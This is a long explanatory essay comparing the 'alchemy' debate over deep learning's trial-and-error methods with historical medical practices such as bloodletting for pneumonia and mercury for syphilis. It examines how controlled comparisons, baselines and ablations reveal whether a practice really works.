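# Practices that seemed to work for centuries and were later shown useless or harmful, and what they imply for trusting deep learning

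## What the question is and where it came from

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, and said in his speech that the field had become alchemy. In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by people. Deep learning, the branch behind nearly all of today's best-known AI systems, trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers by changing those numbers to reduce error on data. Rahimi complained that the people who build these networks pass around techniques that seem to work but that nobody can explain.

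Rahimi had written the speech with Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the two did not intend "alchemy" purely as an insult. Rahimi granted that alchemists gave the world metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and glass. But Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that "leeches were a fine way to cure diseases". Leeches draw blood, and bloodletting is the best-known practice that doctors kept up for centuries because they believed they saw it work. A practice here means any method that people use repeatedly because they believe it works. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services, but he did not want systems that govern health care and public debate to be built on it.

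Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that useful artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. Criticizing engineers for this gap, he wrote, is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He added that theorists like simple phenomena and don't take up complicated ones until they matter in practice.

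LeCun also complained that researchers in his own field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution, although the networks already worked well in many situations. They moved to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. His list of these methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at Rahimi and Recht, whose prize-winning paper was about random features. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* partly defended searching under the street light, because somebody who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where the light is good.

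Rahimi replied within six hours, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that he did not think the problem was one of theory, and that alchemical approaches are important because they "speed us up". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, small enough for a newcomer to learn from. The following week he and Recht explained this further in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). By rigor they meant mainly better experiments, like those a physicist runs to isolate one cause in a complex system. They complained that empirical work had come to mean beating the competition's score, or "trying things until they work". LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted that there would be many specific to neural networks, for the same reason that there is no neat formula for three bodies orbiting one another.

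So LeCun was defending work without theory, while Rahimi was mostly attacking work without proper experiments, and a field can lack either one without lacking the other.

The quarrel is about whether a long record of apparent success justifies trusting a practice that has no explanatory theory, that is, no account of why it works that also predicts when it will fail. People make this inference all the time. It turned out to be wrong for leeches and right for the telescope, so neither a long record nor a missing theory can settle the matter. Both men also picked examples that suited their arguments, and neither list shows how often such practices turn out to work. People don't call medicine alchemy, although it still uses treatments whose mechanism is only partly known, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

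People had better evidence that telescopes worked than that leeches did. A sailor could check what he saw through a telescope by sailing up to the ship, but a doctor whose patient recovered after being bled could not see whether the same patient would have recovered without it.

LeCun has said much the same as Rahimi on this point. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he describes ideas in industrial research labs that rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because nobody challenges or verifies them. He says the whole process of science exists "to prevent you from fooling yourself".

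### How people train a network, and what they choose by trial

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate training with an invented program that gives bank customers a credit score. It has ten layers of 128 units each. Every unit does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the result to every unit in the next layer. Each connection has a weight that determines how much the signal counts. The nine gaps between layers have 128 × 128 connections each, which makes about 150,000 weights. At first the output is meaningless. The programmers feed in a long list of numbers about a past customer and measure how far the output is from the score a human assessor gave that customer. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for millions of past cases.

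One such step is short enough to write down. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give it in this form:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and 𝓛 for the error. ∇𝓛 is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

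The computer finds the weights, but people have to choose nearly everything else. Simon and Kunin's paper groups these choices under four headings. The architecture is the number of layers, what each unit computes, and how the units are connected. The data are the examples. The task, or training target, is whatever the error measures, and a poor choice here is easy to overlook. In the credit example, the target is agreement with the old assessors, not whether borrowers repaid their loans. The learning rule, or optimizer, is the step above or some refinement of it, together with settings such as η.

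People find good choices by trying things, though in principle they could derive them from a theory. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, write that the field still uses methods it found "largely through trial and error". Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, a guide by five experienced practitioners, describes an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork". It adds that research papers tend to gloss over how the final recipe came about, and that experts readily admit some of what they do might not be well justified. François Chollet, then at Google, was harsher in 2018, describing colleagues who rely on "folklore and magic spells" to set their learning rates (quoted in MindBlog, 2018).

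A change to the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a good example of a practice that seems to work without a clear explanation. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer replaced one standard component with a gated version, in which one set of outputs multiplies another to control how much gets through. With the simplest gate, the average score on a collection of language-understanding tasks rose from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and jokingly attributed the success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

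Lately people have let AI agents do the trial and error. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an AI coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes the same kind of loop at the software company Red Hat. The agent changed the code, trained for five minutes, kept the change if the result improved and undid it if not. After 24 hours and 198 experiments it had kept 29 changes, and validation loss (the error on data held back from training) was 2.3% better. This procedure doesn't require an explanation of why a change helped. Karpathy's result on the larger model is more reassuring than the other results, because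 the agent had not picked the changes by their effect on that model.

### What counts as a success

A success signal is an observation that users take as evidence that a practice works. For a doctor it might be a patient's recovery, and for Red Hat's agent it was a lower validation loss after five minutes. In AI research it is very often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems. Nguyen explains that a benchmark is valuable as a proxy for performance in the world, because nobody can test a system on every input it will receive.

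A new method's score means little without a baseline, the older or simpler method it is compared with, and a careless baseline can make the new method look better than it is. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined new optimizers whose inventors had mostly reported training 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard choice. Many of those inventors had run AdamW with settings copied from a well-known earlier recipe. On a small model, changing just one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast, so an optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could have appeared to double the speed. When Wen and colleagues tuned every method with equal care, no rival was more than 1.4 times faster than AdamW, and on the largest model they tried the advantage was about 1.1 times.

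Luck, like a weak baseline, can make a useless change look like an improvement. Each training run begins from a random number, the seed, which fixes the initial weights and typically the order of the examples. Changing the seed alone changes the score somewhat, so researchers who want to know whether a gain is real train several times and look at the spread. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports such figures for many variants of the Transformer. Early in training, the standard version had a loss of 2.245, give or take 0.005. GeGLU, one of Shazeer's gated variants, had a loss of 2.172, a gap far wider than the spread. Another modification, Swish, was at 2.234, which looks like a small gain. By the end of training, GeGLU was still ahead at 1.807, while Swish and the standard version had both finished at 1.865.

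The gated component, then, has no accepted explanation and has nonetheless passed a fair test, which is roughly the situation LeCun was defending.

Such a test is called a controlled comparison. The groups of patients, or the training runs, differ only in whether the practice was used. People who build networks have a large advantage over doctors here, because they can start again from the same weights and data and leave one thing out, as often as their computing budget allows, without harming patients. Still, making the practice the only difference is harder than it sounds. For example, giving two optimizers identical settings can put one at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and at about 0.1 for AdamW. A fair trial uses each method's own best settings and puts the same effort into finding them.

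An ablation is a controlled experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Rahimi and colleagues recommended ablations in 2018 as a remedy for alchemy. Practitioners also use the word for swapping a component. When the company Hugging Face built a small language model, it trained a test version with three billion weights to compare the standard attention mechanism (the part that lets a model relate words to one another) with an alternative. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the alternative matched the standard mechanism and needed much less memory. The standard mechanism worked well, so without that test the company would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

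An ablation also separates the question of whether a given technique helps from the question of whether the whole system works, which are easy to confuse. A network can recognise faces very well even if half the techniques used to build it do nothing, just as a patient can recover after a useless treatment.

### Four verdicts

When a practice does poorly in a comparison, people say it "didn't work". That can mean several things, with very different consequences for trust.

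The practice may be harmful, meaning that results are worse with it than without it, or useless, meaning that results are the same either way. Rahimi alleged that deep learning has practices of both kinds. According to Live Science, which drew on Matthew Hutson's reporting for *Science*, Rahimi found that many algorithms contain added features that contribute essentially nothing, and that many run better with such features removed.

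A practice may also be useful but worse than an alternative. In the Transformer comparison, a variant called ELU ended with a loss of 1.942 against the standard version's 1.865, and scored 64.30 against 69.72 on language understanding. A network built with ELU still learns a great deal of language, and a team that had never tried anything else would have been satisfied with it. Another variant, Swish, brought no gain over the component it replaced, but removing that component without a replacement would make the network far worse. Being no better than the existing option is therefore different from being no better than nothing, and reports that a practice failed its test often omit which of the two was shown.

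Finally, a practice may be useful for a different reason than its users believe. Much of what Rahimi credited to the alchemists belongs here, since they made real glass whatever they believed about the process. *An Addendum to Alchemy* offers a possible modern example in gradient descent, the step-by-step rule given above. Rahimi and Recht think gradient descent has no special power of learning. They argue that it trains deep networks so well because practitioners adjust their architectures until it or one of its relatives can fit them. If that is right, the practice works, but not for the reason usually given. The mistake does no harm until somebody changes the optimizer. A method that reduces the training error faster can then do worse on new data, which a person who had the wrong reason would not expect.

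## Bloodletting and the missing comparison with unbled patients

European doctors drew blood for fevers and inflammations from antiquity until the late nineteenth century. They opened a vein with a lancet or set leeches on the skin over the organ they thought diseased. According to *Once upon a time, inflammation*, the sixteenth-century surgeon Ambroise Paré bled a young man 27 times in four days, and mentioned the case so that young surgeons would be less timid about bleeding. A century later Guy Patin, once dean of the Paris medical school, declared that no remedy in the world worked so many miracles. He had bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy and his son twenty times for a fever.

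*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) reviewed hospital records from the 1820s and 1830s, covering two hospitals in Paris and one in Boston. Pneumonia patients who survived had lost an estimated 830 millilitres of blood on average, usually over about two bleedings, and some had lost more than two litres. George Washington's doctors took nearly 2.4 litres from him during his last illness.

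### What the doctors saw

Bleeding has immediate effects that look like improvement. *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* (Warner, 1980) describes a fever that reached Edinburgh in 1817 and came back in 1826. Patients had a hard, fast pulse, a high temperature and delirium. Doctors first tried wine, sweating and cold water, which did no good. Then they began bleeding patients, and in the second epidemic they generally took 20 to 24 ounces (about 570 to 680 millilitres) at a time, stopping when the patient fainted. The pulse slowed, the temperature dropped, the delirium eased and the patient could sleep.

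Doctors who wrote that bleeding had calmed their patients were right, but they mistook the calm for a sign that the patients were more likely to live.

Benjamin Rush, a signer of the Declaration of Independence and one of the best-known physicians in the United States, made this mistake during a yellow fever epidemic in Philadelphia in 1793. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment versus Authority*, reprints his instructions. The patient was to take a purging powder every six hours until it had emptied the bowels four or five times. If the pulse was then full or tense, the patient was to lose eight or ten ounces of blood, and more if the pulse stayed that way. Rush wrote that the appearance of the blood and its effects on the body had satisfied him that the method was safe and effective, and that he felt "sublime joy" at his success. In his notebook for September 10 he thanked God that, out of a hundred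 patients he had visited or prescribed for that day, "I have lost none".

Rush's note is nearly worthless as evidence that his treatment worked. Patients have to be alive for a doctor to visit them, and the note doesn't show how many of the hundred were dead a week later. Rush was sincere, though. He stayed in the city when others fled, lost his sister and three apprentices to the fever, and took his own treatment when he caught it. Thomas thinks it never occurred to Rush to test the treatment.

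Yet there was a model for such a test. In 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon who, like Rush, studied at Edinburgh, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The pair who ate oranges and lemons improved soonest and most visibly. Lind left nobody untreated, but the comparison still worked because one remedy was so much better than the others.

In Paris, François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them by putting leeches on the skin over the affected organ. A patient with suspected pneumonia might have his whole chest covered with them. French doctors thought highly of Broussais, and in 1833 alone France imported 42 million leeches for medical use, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

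Rush and Broussais did not know how the diseases they treated would develop without treatment. *Pneumonic Fever*, an 1892 paper by the Chicago doctor Edward Wells, added up published figures for 223,730 pneumonia cases, treated in many different ways, and found that about 18% of the patients had died. A doctor who bled all his pneumonia patients would therefore typically see about four in five recover, and he could credit the bleeding each time. Doctors in Buffalo, New York, had used bleeding, and every pneumonia case they reported had ended well. An 1855 editorial, *Pneumonia*, replied that other treatments had equally good records, so these recoveries did not show whether bleeding had helped.

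Only a controlled comparison with unbled patients could show whether bloodletting helped. In the seventeenth century, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed treating some fever patients with bloodletting and others without it, but Brabin found no record that anyone carried out the comparison.

One reason the comparison was missing is that not bleeding a patient looked like neglect. In *Blood-Letting in Pneumonia* (1896), the Texas doctor Perkins recalled that forty years earlier, a physician who lost a pneumonia patient without having bled him "would have aroused the neighborhood" and endangered his own prospects. A physician who had bled the patient ran no such risk. In his own first case, Perkins immediately bled a young farmer until the man felt faint and sick.

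### Hamilton's three surgeons

The earliest report of a test comparing bled and unbled patients comes from the Peninsular War, in which Britain and Portugal fought Napoleon's armies. Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British surgeon serving with the Portuguese army, described it at the end of his 1816 Edinburgh medical thesis on camp fever. Three surgeons received 366 sick soldiers in rotation, a third each. Hamilton and a colleague named Anderson did not bleed their patients, while the third surgeon did. Two of Anderson's patients died, four of Hamilton's, and 35 of the third surgeon's.

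With 122 soldiers in each third, about 29% of the bled patients died, against 2.5% of the others. The main strength of the design was rotation, which kept the surgeons from picking their own patients. A surgeon who picks may bleed the strong and spare the weak, or the reverse, so that the groups differ before treatment. Hamilton also wrote that all the soldiers had, as nearly as possible, the same care and comforts. Even if his account is entirely true, a single surgeon did all the bleeding, so the effects of anything else he did differently or badly would look like effects of bleeding.

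Hamilton's trial may never have happened. His biographer, Lisa Rosner, concluded that it is "almost certainly a fabrication". Hamilton's very detailed diaries do not mention it, and he was also unreliable in other respects.

Milne and Chalmers defend Hamilton in an article for the James Lind Library. They point out that Anderson did serve in that war, and that Hamilton was obsessive about records. He wrote down each patient's age, diet and treatment, made his hospitals send their returns by seven every morning, and won a public commendation for his administration. They add that even if Hamilton invented the trial, it would be remarkable, because he evidently expected alternation and equal conditions to impress his examiners.

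This defence shows that Hamilton could have run such a trial, but it doesn't explain why a man who wrote everything down left it out of his diary. One paragraph by a doubtful witness is also too little evidence for a tenfold difference in deaths. Whether or not the report was true, it had little influence, and it attracted attention only after an archivist catalogued the trunk in 1987.

### Louis compares early bleeding with late

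Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, a Paris physician who doubted Broussais's theory, left far better records. He published his study of bloodletting as an article in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835. He picked 77 pneumonia patients from years of case notes at the hospital of La Charité, choosing only people who had been in perfect health before they fell ill. He described the disease so precisely that all 43 chest physicians who were shown one of his cases in 2001 agreed with his definition.

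Louis compared 41 patients whose bleeding began in the first four days of the illness with 36 whose bleeding began between the fifth and ninth days. The early group was ill for about three days less on average, but 18 of them (44%) died, compared with 9 (25%) of the late group. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

Louis considered whether patients first bled late had died less often because they were already past the worst, but he compared the symptoms of the two groups and found no difference in severity. Age was a bigger problem. The average ages were close, at 41 and 38 years, but by Louis's count nearly twice as many patients over fifty had been bled at the start of the illness as later. He wrote that this must have greatly affected the deaths, and it very probably did, since in Brabin's figures for the same hospital the patients who died were 49 years old on average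 and the survivors 35. The numbers of patients were also small. A modern re-analysis, which the James Lind Library reports, gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the timing made no difference, a gap in deaths at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred.

Patients could also enter the late group only if they were alive and still ill on the fifth day, so everyone who died or recovered before then counted as early. Even if timing had no effect, this would make early bleeding appear to lead to more deaths and shorter illnesses, the two results Louis reported. The bias can't explain much of either result, because these patients were typically ill for more than two weeks.

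The most serious limitation is that all 77 patients were bled, so Louis could compare bleeding on the second day with bleeding on the seventh, but could not tell whether bleeding was better than not bleeding. If bleeding killed one patient in ten regardless of when it was done, it would have added the same share of deaths to both groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the harm. Louis concluded that the usefulness of bloodletting had "narrow limits", but he still advised it for severe inflammations of important organs because he thought it shortened the illness. He also preferred the lancet to leeches, but gave no figures to support this.

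Defenders of bloodletting could reply that Louis had bled his patients too little. A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, who counted 28 deaths among 78 patients, noted that the bleedings were small, generally 10 to 15 ounces, and that most patients had only one or two. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a rival in Paris, bled his patients much more heavily and claimed that between 1 in 8.5 and 1 in 20 of them died.

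A British reviewer of Louis's *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* noticed that the death rate among Bouillaud's patients varied more than twofold between groups that had all received the same copious bleeding, so something besides the treatment must have affected it. A review of *Practical Treatise on Pneumonia, Considered as It Occurs at Different Ages*, by another Paris doctor, Grisolle, quotes him as reporting that Bouillaud took on average more than four pounds of blood from each patient and got no better results than he himself did with scarcely two and a half. Grisolle concluded that the extra two pounds were useless. He could not tell whether taking the first two and a half was useless as well, because he too had no unbled patients for comparison.

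### Patients whom nobody bled

Joseph Dietl, a physician in Vienna, did have unbled patients to compare with those he bled. His book, *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung* ("Bloodletting in Pneumonia"), came out in 1849. American doctors learned his figures from journal notes such as *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc* (1852), which describes three groups. Dietl bled some patients, gave others tartar emetic (a compound of antimony that causes vomiting), and gave the rest "expectant" treatment, meaning that he let the disease run its course. A second note, *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853), reports a later series from a Vienna hospital that had bled no pneumonia patient since 1844 and gave only gum-water or herbal drinks, some with opium or an expectorant.

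| Dietl's pneumonia patients | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series: bled | 85 | 17 | 20.0% |
| First series: tartar emetic, no bleeding | 106 | 22 | 20.8% |
| First series: expectant treatment | 189 | 14 | 7.4% |
| Later series, 1847–1850: nobody bled | 750 | 69 | 9.2% |

If Dietl had compared only bleeding and tartar emetic, two treatments that doctors of his day took seriously, he would have found no difference between them. About 80% of the patients recovered with either one, so both would have seemed to work. The comparison with 189 patients who got neither suggested that both might be doing harm. Homeopathic remedies are so diluted that the *Western Lancet*, a medical journal, spoke of "homoeopathic nothingness", and Dietl reported that patients who took them died at exactly the same rate as those he merely watched.

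Later authors give different numbers for Dietl because they add his groups together. Brabin lists 295 patients treated without bleeding, of whom 36 died. This figure combines the tartar emetic and expectant groups, which raises the death rate without bleeding from 7.4% to 12.2%. Wells lists 1,130 patients and 122 deaths, the sum of all four rows, including the bled patients. He also lists 750 of these patients separately, so his grand total counts them twice.

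The editor of the *Western Lancet* raised sensible objections to Dietl. He asked whether the patients were old or young, well or badly fed, and in pure or foul air, and whether each group had the same type of disease. The groups could have differed in any of these ways because Dietl had not assigned patients to them by lot or in turn.

*On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857) covers five years of patients at Wunderlich's clinic in Leipzig, where those who were bled died less often than those who lost no blood. Of 47 patients whose doctors had bled them, 3 died (6.4%). Of 76 who lost no blood at all, not even from the nose, 13 died (17.1%). These figures exclude patients who arrived already dying.

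Pneumonia patients who were bled at Leipzig died less than half as often as those who were not, more likely because the doctors chose whom to bleed than because bleeding helped. Doctors were taught to bleed only vigorous patients with a strong pulse, who are more likely than feeble ones to survive pneumonia whatever the treatment. Hamilton's rotation, if it took place, protected against this kind of selection.

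### Adding up the hospitals

Brabin pooled the European hospital series from roughly 1820 to 1860 with one from Boston. Of the 2,648 pneumonia patients who were bled, 527 (19.9%) died, compared with 447 (12.8%) of the 3,486 who were not. The death rate was about 1.55 times as high among the bled patients, and chance is not a plausible explanation with this many patients.

The bled and unbled patients mostly come from different years, because hospitals gave up bleeding and afterwards reported how patients fared without it. In the meantime, doctors could also have changed what they counted as pneumonia, which patients they admitted, what they fed them and which other drugs they gave. Any of these changes would alter the death rate, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of stopping bleeding. Many of the reports also don't record age and sex consistently.

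Some hospitals recorded death rates both with and without bleeding, and the size of the difference varied. At the Seraphim hospital in Stockholm, Magnus Huss lost 11.5% of 1,040 patients in 1840–1847, when he bled them, and 10.2% of 1,576 patients in 1848–1855, when he didn't. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The difference was much larger at the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh, where 34.3% of 648 bled patients died in 1839–1849. John Hughes Bennett, a professor at the university, lost only 3 of 115 unbled patients there, or 2.6%, in 1849–1863. Bennett also fed his patients well, with beef tea among other things, and credited the diet with much of the improvement.

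Much of the pooled result comes from Edinburgh. The 648 patients bled there account for 222 of the 527 deaths among all bled patients. Excluding them lowers the death rate with bleeding to 15.3%. Excluding Bennett's 115 patients as well makes the rate without bleeding 13.2% and reduces the difference from seven percentage points to about two.

Death rates in pneumonia statistics often differed by seven or even twenty percentage points for reasons unrelated to bloodletting. *The Experience of Various Kinds of Treatment in Pneumonia* (1855) found death rates from 3% to 31% across some 7,000 cases, and noted that a doctor could lower his own rate by choosing patients of favourable age and taking few women and few complicated cases. Wells lists death rates of 3.6% for the German army in peacetime and 26.1% for the American army during the Civil War. He also warned that doctors who report cases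 to advertise a favourite treatment tend to leave out those that would worsen their results.

Heavy bloodletting probably killed some pneumonia patients. The pooled figures and Dietl's both support this, and it is hard to see how losing two litres of blood would help somebody who is short of oxygen. But the size of the harm is unknown, and for a single moderate bloodletting the evidence is too weak to distinguish harm from no effect.

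### Why doctors put the lancet away

The dates don't fit well with the common account that doctors gave up bloodletting after Louis and his successors counted the dead. Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis's book appeared in 1835, and the James Lind Library finds the book's effect on practice hard to assess.

Warner shows that bloodletting began to decline in Edinburgh when the epidemic fever changed. The epidemics of 1817 and 1826 were relapsing fever, which gave patients a pounding pulse. The next big epidemic, in 1831, was mostly typhus, which left patients weak. Doctors bled them at first, found that they fainted after losing two or three ounces, and switched to alcohol and other stimulants. One physician at the Royal Infirmary wrote that he stopped bleeding fever patients altogether during that epidemic and that nobody had revived the practice since. Bleeding for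 pneumonia seems to have declined more slowly, since Brabin counts 648 patients bled in the 1840s. By the mid-1850s doctors seldom bled for pneumonia either.

Physicians who hardly ever bled patients still called bleeding "one of the grandest agents in the practice of medicine", so they needed to explain why they had stopped using it. In the early 1850s William Pulteney Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, argued that all inflammatory diseases, including pneumonia, had changed since the early 1830s from a strong type that required bleeding to a weak type in which patients could not tolerate it. Such a change would have justified both the earlier use of bleeding and its abandonment.

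Alison had three reasons for his view. The epidemic fever really had changed, his own patients seemed weaker to him than patients used to be, and pneumonia patients did unexpectedly well under homeopathy. Dietl's figures also show this last pattern, and the natural explanation is that many patients recover without treatment and always have. Alison inferred instead that the disease must have become milder. Other doctors proposed that people had changed, and blamed town life, tea and coffee, railway travel or tobacco.

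Comparing death rates across dates could not refute Alison's theory that pneumonia had grown milder around 1831. If it had, death rates would have fallen when bleeding stopped even if bleeding had once been a good treatment. Only a comparison of patients treated in the same years, and assigned to be bled or not without regard to their condition, could have settled the question, and by then it was too late to test the pneumonia of the 1820s. Most of the profession's leaders had bled patients freely as young men, and Warner thinks the theory spread mainly because it spared the profession the embarrassment of admitting that this had been a mistake.

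Bennett took his degree in 1837, spent four years in France and Germany, and came back devoted to the microscope. In a lecture to students in 1855 he said that bleeding in pneumonia had always been wrong, and two years later he debated the question with colleagues in the city's medical society. He argued mainly from his own theory of how tissue forms, which held that the inflamed lung needed nourishment to clear itself and that bleeding deprived it of this. He added hospital statistics in support. A colleague observed in 1857 that practice had changed quietly and that doctors were only now starting to ask why. Alison credited observation at the bedside and Bennett credited advances in pathology, but neither side claimed that a trial had caused the change.

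Counting may have mattered more elsewhere. Brabin thinks that the hospital figures contributed to the mid-century decline in bloodletting. Vienna is a plausible example, since Dietl collected his numbers in the same years that a hospital there gave up bleeding for pneumonia. Even so, the figures fully persuaded few people. In 1860 Gibbs, a doctor in New York State, wrote in *Monthly Summary of Medical Journalism* that he had not bled for any inflammation in three years and had seen no reason to regret it. He still had "a high appreciation of bloodletting" under certain circumstances, though he apparently never encountered them.

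At an American medical meeting in 1881, a Dr. Wile urged his colleagues to bleed patients in the first stage of pneumonia. According to the report of the *Section on Practice of Medicine, Materia Medica and Physiology*, a critic objected that one in thirteen of Wile's patients had died, far more than under supportive care. But that rate, 7.7%, was lower than the death rate among Dietl's 750 unbled patients. After half a century of statistics, doctors still did not agree on how many pneumonia patients would die if they were not bled.

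William Osler's 1892 textbook, *The Principles and Practice of Medicine*, recommended a moderate bleeding of about half a litre for pneumonia. Later editions kept the advice until 1947, on the grounds that bleeding lowers the pressure in the veins when the heart is failing. Brabin suggests that bleeding might also help some patients by removing iron, which bacteria need. A moderate bleeding early in the illness could therefore slow the infection, which would fit the shorter illnesses Louis saw. Nobody has run a randomized trial of bleeding in pneumonia.

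## Mercury in syphilis and in teething powders

Doctors who treated syphilis with mercury usually judged the result soon after the first sore had healed, but the disease can take decades to do its worst damage. By contrast, a doctor who bled a pneumonia patient knew within a few weeks whether the patient had survived.

### A disease that seems to go away

Syphilis is a bacterial infection spread mostly through sex. According to the review *Syphilis*, a painless, hardened ulcer called a chancre appears where the bacteria entered the body, two to six weeks after infection. Immune cells kill most of the bacteria there, and the chancre heals by itself in a few weeks. But some bacteria spread through the blood and cause the secondary stage, with symptoms such as rashes and throat ulcers, which also go away. A latent stage without symptoms follows, often lasting years. Some patients then develop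 tertiary syphilis, which can damage the skin, bones, heart and nervous system.

*Acquired syphilis* divides untreated patients into thirds once their secondary symptoms have cleared. One third get rid of the infection, another third keep testing positive but have no further symptoms, and the rest develop tertiary syphilis years or decades later.

A doctor could therefore give a man with a chancre almost anything and see the sore heal. If a rash followed, the doctor could repeat the treatment and see the rash disappear. The man might then stay well for twenty years or for life. Patients also tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so they would usually improve somewhat anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

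Guaiacum, a wood from the Americas, was mercury's main rival and benefited in the same way. It was gentler than mercury, and many sixteenth-century doctors were sure it cured syphilis. The German scholar Ulrich von Hutten described the treatment in 1519, and The Hospitalist reports that he died of syphilis four years later, despite having taken guaiacum.

### Salivation as a sign that the dose was working

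Doctors rubbed mercury ointment into patients' skin or gave them mercury by mouth, often as calomel, a white powder made of mercury and chlorine. The mercury poisoned them, and *From Praising the Remedy to Eulogising the Patient* lists uncontrollable salivation, tremors, lost teeth, decaying jawbones and kidney damage among the effects.

Doctors aimed to produce salivation, and according to The Hospitalist the target was originally "some few liters per diem". Many believed that a cure had to carry diseased matter out of the body, and litres of saliva appeared to do that. In *A Treatise on the Medical Properties of Mercury* (1782), the surgeon John Howard argued that success always depended on the change in the body as salivation approached and while it lasted, and that, other things being equal, a more violent change produced a stronger cure. Howard knew that some patients got better with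 hardly any salivation, but he held that the essential internal effects had occurred without it.

Later surgeons wanted less saliva but kept the principle. A review titled *A Practical Treatise on Venereal Diseases* quotes the surgeon Colles, who recommended moderate salivation for at least a month. His colleague Judd wanted the gums tender and red for 24 to 30 days, with a coppery taste on waking. Judd warned that a patient who took less ran all the risks of mercury without its protection, and might even get secondary symptoms as a result. A surgeon who followed Judd could therefore blame a relapse on too little mercury.

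Doctors could tell from sore gums that mercury had entered the body, which is useful to know when a drug works, but they could not tell from them whether it had any effect on syphilis.

Doctors also used calomel for fevers and many other acute illnesses, where salivation misled them in a different way. In *The Remedial Value of Mercury* (1872), the Kentucky physician Lunsford Yandell recalled the practice of his student days fifty years earlier. Doctors noticed that patients began to recover as soon as they salivated, and "the inference was natural" that the salivation had cured them. But mercury takes time to produce salivation, so patients who died quickly never salivated. Those who did had already survived the most dangerous days, just as Louis's pneumonia patients had to live to the fifth day to enter the late-bled group. Yandell remembered hospital wards in Baltimore that stank of the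 patients' breath, with rows of people with swollen faces and bowls under their chins.

By 1872 Yandell thought experience had refuted the idea that salivation cures, but he made much the same mistake about cholera. He wrote that he had never seen a cholera patient die once calomel had restored what looked like bile in the stools. But a patient whose bowels are returning to normal is probably recovering with or without calomel. Researchers who experimented on dogs had reported that mercury reduces the flow of bile. Yandell replied that a hundred years of clinical experience were worth more to a practitioner than a vast number of animal experiments.

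### The British army counts its cases

In the early nineteenth century nearly all British surgeons believed that untreated syphilis would spread through the body until it destroyed the patient. A few army surgeons had evidence against this, because Portuguese doctors treated the disease without mercury and the expected horrors did not follow. Some surgeons in the German regiments of the British service also officially refused to prescribe mercury. Fergusson, the British surgeon who reported this, attributed their refusal to "the most brutal ignorance".

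Then several army surgeons also tried treating patients without mercury, and the army collected results from its regiments. The American physician John Ware summarized them for colleagues at home in *Some account of the late experiments on Syphilis* (1820). The army's figures, as he gives them, cover 4,767 men with genital sores.

| | Without mercury | With mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,940 | 2,827 |
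| Developed secondary symptoms | 96 (4.9%) | 51 (1.8%) |
| Average time for the first sore to heal | 21 days | 33 days |
| Average time for secondary symptoms to clear | 36 days | 45 days |
| Became unfit for service | 0 | 2 |

Without mercury, the sores healed twelve days sooner, but secondary symptoms were 2.7 times as common. With this many men, chance can't plausibly explain either difference.

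Both results could be true effects of mercury. It may have killed enough bacteria to prevent some secondary symptoms while also poisoning the patient and slowing the healing of his sore. The average of 33 days may also partly reflect the length of the treatment. If army surgeons already gave month-long courses like those that Colles and Judd recommended, they may not have declared a man cured until he had finished.

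Treatment without mercury was clearly better for getting soldiers back to duty. Including time with secondary symptoms, the men were ill for an average of about 23 days without mercury and 34 with it. These averages leave out tertiary syphilis, because nobody followed the soldiers for decades.

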